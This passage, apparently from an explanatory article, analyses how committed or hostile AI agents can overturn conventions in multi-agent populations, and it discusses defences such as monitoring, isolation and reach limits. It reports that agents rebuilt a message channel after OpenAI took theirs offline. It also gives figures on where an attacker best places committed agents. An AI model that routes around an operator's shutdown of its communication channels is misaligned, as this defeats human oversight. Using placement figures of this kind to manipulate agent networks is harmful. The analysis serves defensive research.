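| Position of committed agents | Agents, γ = 2.5 | Link ends, γ = 2.5 | Agents, γ = 5 | Link ends, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 16% | 6.4% | 13% |
| Random | 16.0% | 16% | 12.8% | 13% |
| Fewest links | 34.9% | 17% | 15.4% | 13% |

On the skewed network, an attacker needs about six times as many committed agents at random positions as at hubs, and 13 times as many at the least-connected positions. But the committed agents hold almost the same share of link ends in all three cases. Meetings in these runs took place along randomly chosen links, so that share is also the chance that an agent's next partner is committed. Hubs seem to be effective because they take part in more meetings, and there is no sign in the medians that each meeting with a hub has more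 effect.

Results varied widely around the medians, depending on the model and the word. When committed agents were placed at random on the skewed network, the median share needed to displace a population's preferred word was 15 per cent for GPT-4o and 37 per cent for QwQ-32B. In 15 cases, all with Llama, the convention collapsed without any committed agents, and in seven others it changed only when every agent was committed. An attack from hubs never needed more committed agents than one from random positions, but 3 per cent is not a general safety limit.

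Hubs played a smaller part in forming a convention than in overturning one. They usually reached a given level of agreement slightly before other agents, but by then they had typically taken part in more than eight times as many meetings. For three of the four models, agreement came fastest when everyone could meet everyone and slowest when each agent had four fixed partners, which took up to 12 times as long. But fixed partners occasionally helped. Llama agents never agreed on "young" or "old" in a fully mixed population, but always did on the two most even networks. They failed to agree on those networks too when the researchers constantly reshuffled the links.

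### Why this is a tipping point

An epidemic threshold is a minimum for how easily something spreads, whatever the number of first cases. In the naming game, the threshold is a minimum number of committed agents, which never change their word. A single committed agent usually fails to spread its word in a large population, because its partners keep hearing the old word from everyone else.

A simplified rule shows how this works. Suppose an ordinary agent says the new word only if it heard it in at least three of its last five meetings. If a share x of all words heard are new, the chance of that is

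f(x) = 10x³(1 − x)² + 5x⁴(1 − x) + x⁵

At x = 0.01 this is about one in 100,000, so the new word recruits far fewer agents than it needs to sustain itself. If committed agents hold a share c of the link ends, the share of new words settles where

x = c + (1 − c)f(x)

When c is 10 per cent, x stops rising at about 11 per cent, but when c is 20 per cent, x keeps rising until the new word takes over. The outcome changes when c reaches 16.5 per cent. This is close to the median on the skewed network, though real models follow a variety of rules and the closeness may be accidental.

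The difference also makes hubs less important than they are in an epidemic, where a hub's importance grows with the square of its degree. A committed agent needs no persuading, so only its share of meetings counts. On the skewed network, the best-connected 2.5 per cent of agents account for about half of the sum of squared degrees but only 16 per cent of the link ends. Hubs can eliminate an epidemic threshold, but they only lower the tipping point.

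### Monitoring and limits on reach

A shared board is easier to watch than 1,200 separate conversations, so monitoring it is a natural form of hub protection. But the operator has to know that the board exists, and removing a hub gives little lasting protection if the agents can build a new one. OpenAI had taken the agents' earlier channel offline and rebuilt the service in early July, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to leave messages there.

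For the same reason, test environments must actually be isolated. Wu and colleagues found that some public testing systems kept test runs apart, while others let supposedly separate runs reach one another. After the attack, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and closer monitoring of the agents' reasoning. These measures reduce both the number of links and the chance that a message succeeds.

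Limiting how many agents can read one sender's messages is a more general safeguard. In the invented example, a limit of 40 readers would lower R from 24 to 0.8. The limit must cover everything an agent sends, because if each message had its own limit, the agent could reach new readers by posting again. The limit must also be stricter if agents are easier to persuade. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) calculate from published success rates that a channel with ten readers can be enough for an outbreak, even with the most resistant model in the comparison they used.

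Such limits are less clearly beneficial against committed agents. In Passaro and colleagues' more even network, the median critical share is higher than in their skewed one when the committed agents sit at hubs (6.4 per cent against 2.6), but lower when they are placed at random (12.8 per cent against 16). Evening out the links therefore protects best against an attacker who can choose positions. Operators could instead keep the hubs and control who occupies them, which would preserve fast coordination but require them to know the network.

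Neither approach helps if all agents react to the same outside source. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, one fake headline caused a crash in every run with 400 trading agents. The agents did not have to persuade one another, so limiting their messages would have changed little. Automatic trading halts and loss limits that operated outside the language models prevented the crash.
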